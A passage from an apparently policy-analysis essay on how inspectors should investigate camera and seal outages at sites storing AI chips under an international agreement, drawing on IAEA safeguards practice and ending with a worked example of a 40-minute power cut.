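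Software could still reduce missed events indirectly, by making important events a larger share of what the reviewer sees. If one of the 700 events matters, it is 0.14% of the full set but 9% of the 11 that remain after filtering. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer misses 30% of important events when working alone, but only 15% of those the software passes on. The software and reviewer together then miss fewer important events than the reviewer alone, as long as the software misses fewer than about 18% of them (0.82 × 0.85 ≈ 0.70).

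But people check less carefully when they trust the software. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia asked online volunteers to find a letter T among similar shapes, with or without simulated software that marked suspected targets. Without help, the volunteers were right 79% of the time and missed 28% of the targets. Even software that was right only half the time improved their overall accuracy, and better software improved it more. But the better the software, the less often they caught its mistakes. They often missed more than half of the targets it failed to mark.

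A few nuclear experts did better in a second task, spotting cooling towers in photographs. Wrong markings misled novices, but the experts did no worse with them than when working alone. This is encouraging, but the group was small, cooling towers are easy for nuclear experts to recognise, and the software was right only 80% of the time. Inspectors may trust a tool more if it almost never seems to be wrong. In a different task, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* found that reviewers of classified documents were more confident when they followed a wrong suggestion than when they correctly ignored one.

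Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting such software to flag too much rather than too little, because people can quickly reject a wrong marking but rarely find an unmarked target. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes an additional check used for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Software selects images of silicon sensors that may have defects, and inspectors also receive 10% of the images it passed as normal. In the Euratom example, this would add 69 events to the 11 and still save 89% of the work. Any single missed event would have only a one in ten chance of being in the sample, but over many cameras the sample would show how often the software misses events.

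Random checks matter more if the host is trying to defeat the software. *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024) describes a Sandia algorithm that trains only on normal footage and flags whatever looks different. Sandia has passed it on to the IAEA. The algorithm needs no examples of theft, which suits chip sites, but the host largely determines what normal looks like. If technicians wheel covered carts out of the storage room every evening during three months of training, the algorithm will probably not flag the cart that carries the chips.

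## Investigating an outage whose cause is unknown

Inspectors who decide case by case how seriously to take each outage are more likely to dismiss a real warning or accuse an honest host than inspectors who follow a fixed procedure. The chip proposals contain no such procedure, but most of one could be drawn from IAEA practice.

After an outage, inspectors need to find out whether the chips are still there and why the monitoring failed. They can usually count the chips within a day or so, but finding the cause may take weeks, and the IAEA needed about two years to explain the failures of its first digital cameras. The procedure is therefore to secure and count the chips without waiting for an explanation.

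### Notice, freeze and access

The host starts the procedure by reporting any power cut, broken seal, blocked camera or damage in a monitored area as soon as it finds out. The IAEA expects to hear by "the fastest means available" when something has compromised a seal or camera, for example when somebody breaks a seal by mistake or in an emergency. INFCIRC/153 is the model for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its paragraph 68 formally requires a state to send the agency a special report if it may have lost more than a specified amount of nuclear material, or if containment has unexpectedly changed enough that somebody could remove material. The agency can then make a special inspection to check the report.

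The duty to report does not depend on why the containment changed, so a state can report a damaged door without admitting wrongdoing. A chip agreement should keep that feature but require reports of more kinds of events. A power cut that leaves the cameras in darkness does not alter any wall or seal, so a host could claim, on a narrow reading of paragraph 68, that it had nothing to report.

Early notice also commits the host to an account before it knows what the verifier's data show. The first message need only report what the host's staff saw and when, with a full explanation due within a day. Until that explanation arrives, the verifier should acknowledge the message but say nothing about its own logs, so that a dishonest host cannot fit its story to the battery readings. Small errors should not count against the host, since even an honest one may get a time wrong by a few minutes.

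The next step is to freeze the scene. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to "freeze" unverified nuclear material until inspectors can measure it. At a chip site, the host would stop moving chips in the affected area, hold vehicles at the gate until inspectors had searched them, and leave the failed equipment alone. A resident inspector would put fresh seals on the doors and set up a battery-powered camera. Without a freeze, a host that had removed chips would have extra hours to bring them back, and an honest repair crew could destroy evidence that would clear the host. Fire and rescue crews should be free to cut any seal they need to.

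The freeze has to cover transfers between all of the host's chip sites until the count is over. Otherwise, the host could hide missing chips by borrowing replacements from another site. The IAEA lists a similar way to hide a diversion of nuclear material, which is to borrow material from other facilities in the same state for the duration of an inspection. Matching the chips' hardware keys to the register would expose borrowed chips, but checking serial numbers alone might not.

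A freeze causes the host little disruption in a storage hall, where chips rarely move. In a working data centre, technicians replace parts every day, so the freeze should end once the verifier's deadline for counting has passed. Otherwise a slow verifier could delay the host's repairs indefinitely.

The deadline for access should depend on how many chips could have left. By the earlier figures, a banned training run takes about 11,700 H100-days. If inspectors must arrive within half the time the missing chips would need to complete the run, they have about six days for a hall of 1,000 H100s and about 14 hours for one of 10,000. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues gives a host five days just to explain itself, which is too slow for the larger hall. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) makes the same point about a possible US-China agreement to declare large training runs in advance.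 He calls for a rapid challenge process because an agreement that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

### Logs, devices and outside records

Once the doors are sealed, inspectors copy the logs of every device in the area before anyone restarts it, because a restart can overwrite the last entries. They then install a spare and take the failed device away in a sealed container. The spare restores monitoring at once, so engineers can examine the original for as long as they need.

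In the laboratory, engineers should inspect the device's housing before they read its logs. The IAEA does not draw conclusions from a device's data if somebody has compromised a security-critical part, such as the one that holds its keys. Engineers can treat the logs as evidence if the housing is intact, but if somebody has opened it, they should use the logs only to look for clues. The host should be able to watch the examination, as Grossi offered Iran in the Karaj dispute, so that it cannot easily claim that the verifier planted the damage.

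The verifier then compares the logs with records that other people made.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can help settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply to the site | Grid operator | Whether the cut began outside the site | The host state may control the operator |
| Doors and staff badges | Host | Who could have been in the hall | The host can edit it |
| Vehicles at the gate | Host and verifier | Whether a large load could have left | It misses what a person carries out |
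| Satellite images | Commercial companies | Whether lights went out or trucks came | Satellites rarely pass at the right minute |

Door records are the most useful of these and the easiest to falsify. As a partial remedy, a chip host could send each day's planned deliveries, repairs and visits to a secure electronic mailbox. Operators of some nuclear plants already send information about receipts, shipments and work in progress to such a mailbox, sometimes daily, mainly so that inspectors can come at short notice. If a technician's badge opened the hall during a power cut, the verifier could check whether the host had declared the visit beforehand. This would catch a host that improvised, but not one that had planned a theft and declared a repair for the same night.

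Other governments may also volunteer information, and the IAEA accepts such reports from states. These reports can direct inspectors to a truck or a warehouse, but a rival government may be mistaken or have its own motives, so no finding should rest on them alone.

### The US–UK exercise of 2011

*The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (Tanner, Benz et al., ESARDA Bulletin, 2014) describes a 2011 exercise in which American and British experts rehearsed monitoring the dismantlement of a nuclear weapon. Two fictional nuclear-armed states had agreed to take apart a warhead, represented by some fissile material and simulated explosives. The hardest part was the disassembly, when the monitors had to leave the building and their cameras could not record the work.

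The two sides surrounded the work area with temporary barriers and joined the panels with adhesive seals. Cameras covered the gap between the barriers and the walls, and others covered the ceiling. Data centre operators might want a similar arrangement, with cameras that cover the edges of a hall but not the servers in use.

The monitors also had to protect the cameras. Each camera sat in a tamper-evident enclosure with a random pattern of particles that identified it. Each was also in view of at least one other camera, so anyone who walked up to it would be recorded. The cables and recorders were in view too. This works well against a person who approaches one camera at a time, but not against a power failure that stops them all.

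The participants concluded that seals and enclosures could only partly make up for the loss of the camera system, and they wanted further layers of protection on the barriers, ceiling and floor. Tanner and colleagues describe no actual camera failure, so this was a judgement, but the details they report support it. No camera covered the floor inside the barriers, and inspecting it by eye was subjective. Close-up photographs of the seals clearly showed damage, but the participants wanted a second source of evidence on how it had happened. Wide photographs of the barriers were not sharp enough to identify changes reliably, let alone explain them.

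Reviewing the data caused the most trouble. At the start and end of each working day, the monitors came in to download the recordings, and the two sides made two copies together. The monitors' copy stayed in a tamper-indicating container while the host checked the other for secrets, and only then could the monitors analyse theirs. This took longer than either side had expected, which left the monitors less time to investigate anomalies and reduced their confidence in the data and in the monitoring as a whole.

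A chip verifier could avoid much of this delay by first asking only for pictures from around the time of the outage. If eight cameras each take a picture every ten seconds, they take 7,680 pictures from an hour before a 40-minute outage to an hour after it. Software could pick out the few that differ. The parties could also agree in advance that the host need not review pictures of closed rack doors, because those pictures contain no secrets.

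### Counting the chips whatever the cause

Inspectors should count the chips after every monitoring gap, without first deciding what caused it. As the inspection game showed, automatic recounts remove most of the reward for staging failures. A host also cannot delay access by arguing about the cause, and inspectors never have to choose which outages warrant a visit. As at Natanz, an honest host does not have to prove that a failure was an accident.

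The most obvious objection to counting the chips after an outage is that it takes a lot of inspector time. One dark camera affects 12 or 13 racks, but a power cut can affect a whole hall, and counting every chip in a hall of 100 racks would take 100 to 200 hours. After a power cut, the verifier will usually have to count only a sample, which can reveal a large theft but will often miss a small one.

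A count also cannot reveal whether chips left, did forbidden work and came back. The verifier can calculate how much this matters from the length of the gap. A storage hall with 100 racks of 64 chips holds 6,400. In a 40-minute gap, those chips could have done at most 178 chip-days of work, about 1.5% of a banned run, even if they had all left and moving them took no time. After a short gap, a full count is therefore enough to settle almost everything except whether somebody altered the chips. In a three-month gap, the same chips could have completed about 50 banned runs, so a full count at the end would prove very little.

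Counting the chips is the right check after a monitoring gap in a storage hall, but in a working data centre the verifier also needs evidence of what the chips computed, because running chips can be misused without leaving the building. Ten thousand unmonitored H100s could finish a banned run in 28 hours, and all of them would still be in their racks when the inspectors came.

Hosts will object to the access itself. Daley argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and an inspector who comes to count chips can look at everything on the way to the rack. A rival might cause outages to get inspectors inside. An agreement can limit the exposure by fixing the inspectors' route and letting the host cover other equipment. Inspectors would see little in a hall of sealed storage racks even without these limits.

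A verifier that counts the chips after every outage should still look for the cause when every rack is full, though it may be inclined not to. A host could stage harmless outages to learn how quickly inspectors come and which racks they open first. The search no longer has to be quick once the count has shown that nothing is missing.

### Two independent systems

The IAEA normally puts two measures, such as a camera and a seal, on material that is difficult to verify again. Under its all-or-nothing rule, described earlier, inspectors have to re-verify the material if either one fails. Chips are easy to count, so inspectors at a chip site can instead use the second measure to decide where to start and how many racks to open. The table gives one possible rule for racks that have both a camera and a seal.

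| Camera | Seal | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view throughout | Intact | Routine random checks only |
| Dark or blocked | Intact | Open a small random sample of the racks |
| Clear view, no opening visible | Alarm | Open that rack |
| Dark or blocked | Alarm | Open that rack without delay, and a sample of the others |

The sample can be smaller in the second case because a thief would also have had to defeat the seals. Suppose the verifier worries about losing eight of 100 racks, which together hold 512 chips. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would have to open 32 racks for a 95% chance of finding at least one that is empty. If the seals have worked throughout, the verifier might accept a 50% chance, which takes nine racks, and rely on the seals' logs for much of the remaining assurance.

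If the same power cut disabled both systems, however, the inspectors should open 32 racks.

### Three possible findings

At the end of the investigation, the verifier reports separately on the chips and on the cause of the outage. For the chips, it states how many the inspectors counted and whether any were missing. In its statement for 2019, the IAEA reported finding "no indication of the diversion" of declared material, which is a claim only about the evidence. A chip verifier that opened ten of 100 racks should likewise report that it found no sign of missing chips, not that all the chips were there.

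For the cause, there are three possible findings.

The finding is "accident shown" when the verifier has identified a specific cause that explains every trace, including the timing, the devices affected and any damage, and at least one piece of the evidence comes from outside the host's control. A battery log showing a six-week decline meets this standard, but a general belief that most outages are accidents does not.

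A finding of "tampering shown" means the verifier has evidence that an accident could not plausibly have produced, such as a substitute seal, a cut cable with a patch over the cut, or a housing with tool marks and erased keys. The IAEA counts any unauthorised or undeclared attempt to open or alter its equipment as tampering, which includes a technician opening a camera to fix it and telling nobody. Bean, Blair and Pickett distinguish nuisance tampering from malicious attack. The finding should therefore describe what somebody did, and name a culprit or a purpose only if separate evidence supports it. As at Karaj, the culprit could be a foreign state.

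When the evidence meets neither the standard for accident nor the standard for tampering, the verifier should classify the cause as unknown and record why the evidence was insufficient. The record should distinguish a device that left no trace of the cause from one that the host threw away. If the host refused access or withheld a log, that is a breach of the procedure, whatever caused the outage.

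The IAEA usually reports inspection results to the state within 60 days, including any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved, and treats this report as preliminary. A chip verifier could report its count within two or three days and its finding on the cause within 60 days. If the cause is still unknown by then, the finding should remain "unknown" until new evidence appears.

Investigators can report that the cause of an outage is unknown without accusing anyone. As a precedent, the IAEA stated in the summary of its 2019 report that it could no longer conclude, for one state, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, but it did not name the state.

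The parties should agree on the consequences of each possible finding before the first outage. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach, with graduated responses such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. A finding of tampering by an unidentified person might lead to more inspectors and better locks, while tampering together with missing chips would call for the most serious response.

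### Repeated unknowns at one site

One unexplained outage is weak evidence of tampering, but several at the same site can be informative. In the earlier example, the verifier could not explain 30 out of 100 failures. At that rate, a site with 2.8 accidental outages a year would average 0.84 unexplained ones. If these occur independently, a site with no tampering has a 5% chance of three or more unexplained outages in a year and a 1% chance of four or more.

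If a host also stages one unexplained outage a year, the chance of three or more unexplained outages rises to 28%. This is a better signal than the total number of outages, since a threshold of seven total outages caught the same host in only about 9% of years. A clever host would respond by staging outages that look fully explained, but those are harder to arrange because at least one piece of evidence has to come from a source the host doesn't control.

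About five in every 100 honest sites would reach three unexplained outages each year, so the response to a third should be technical. The verifier could add battery lamps, put a second camera on a separate supply and visit more often. A common fund should pay for this, or hosts will be tempted to invent explanations. After four unexplained outages, independent engineers could inspect the site's wiring and building, and inspectors could open more racks after each gap in monitoring. Unexplained outages alone should never lead to a finding of tampering, however many there are, because damp or bad wiring can cause any number of them. Outages that share a cause, even an unidentified one, should count as one.

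Every case then goes into a log that the verifier's teams share across all sites. Each entry gives the finding and the evidence for it. It also gives the device's model and age, the symptoms and the conditions in the room, so that engineers can spot the same fault at sites run by different hosts.

Such a log is sensitive. Daley warns that patterns of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is, and that states must consider what an adversary could infer from stored data with future tools. He proposes specifying what each monitoring channel can reveal, testing it for leaks, limiting how long anyone keeps the data, and giving the inspected party evidence that it can audit. For the outage log, this could mean replacing site names with codes and deleting the pictures once a case is closed. The codes should stay constant so that the verifier can still count the unexplained outages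 at each site.

### A 40-minute power cut

Suppose the hall with 6,400 stored H100s has eight cameras, and each of its 100 racks has an electronic seal. The cameras and seals run on batteries, but the lamps and network equipment do not. Two inspectors live nearby.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 03:10 | The mains supply fails. The cameras switch to their batteries, but their pictures turn black, and the seals lose their connection to the verifier. |
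| 03:19 | The host's night manager telephones the verifier to report a power cut. |
| 03:26 | The seal on rack 37 records that its loop is open for 11 seconds. Nobody at the verifier knows this yet. |
| 03:50 | The power returns. |
| 03:51 | The seals reconnect and send their logs, which raises the alarm for rack 37. |
| 04:05 | The inspectors arrive and put new seals on the hall doors. The host stops all movements of chips and vehicles. |
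| 04:15 | The inspectors start opening racks. |
| 14:00 | They have opened ten racks and counted 640 chips. None is missing. |

The inspectors must finish in this hall within about 22 hours, half the time that 6,400 H100s would need for a banned run. The cameras were blind and one seal raised an alarm, so the last row of the rule above applies, and the inspectors open rack 37 and nine others chosen at random. They open rack 37 second and do not tell the host which seal raised the alarm.

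That evening the host says that a guard checking the hall with a torch brushed against a cable at about 03:30, on what he thought was rack 37. The door log, which runs on its own battery, shows his badge entering at 03:21 and leaving at 03:33. The host named the right rack without help from the verifier, so it probably did not invent the story after seeing which racks the inspectors opened. But a guard who had opened the loop on purpose would also have known the rack's number.

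The power cut is easy to classify as "accident shown". All eight cameras logged the loss of outside power at 03:10, and the grid operator's records show that the line was dead until 03:50. A foreign-owned factory on the same line stopped at the same moment. Two days later the inspectors photographed a transformer with burnt insulation. The transformer fault explains every trace, and the host does not control the factory's records.

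The seal alarm is harder to explain. If accidents disable two seals a year out of 500, as assumed before, a hall with 100 seals would have 0.4 such accidents a year. The chance of one happening by coincidence in a particular 40 minutes is about one in 33,000. The alarm was therefore almost certainly connected with the power cut, but the connection could be innocent, since someone could have bumped into the seal in the dark.

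An electrical fault in the seal is unlikely, since it had its own battery and the other 99 seals recorded nothing. Engineers find a kink in the fibre and show in the laboratory that a bend that sharp blocks the light. This fits the guard's account, but the guard could also have bent the fibre on purpose, to learn whether anyone would notice a seal alarm during a power cut. The cameras could have shown which happened, but they recorded only darkness. The guard's statement and the door log both come from the host.

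By the standard above, the finding for the seal alarm is "cause unknown", because no evidence from outside the host's control shows what bent the fibre. Many inspectors would write "accident", and they would probably be right. The verifier reports that it found no sign of missing chips, that the power cut was an accident and that the cause of the seal alarm is unknown. The site now has one "cause unknown" finding for the year, which has no consequences for the host.

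With battery lamps, the cameras would have recorded the guard and rack 37. The inspectors would then have had to open one rack instead of ten, and the verifier could probably have identified the cause of the alarm.
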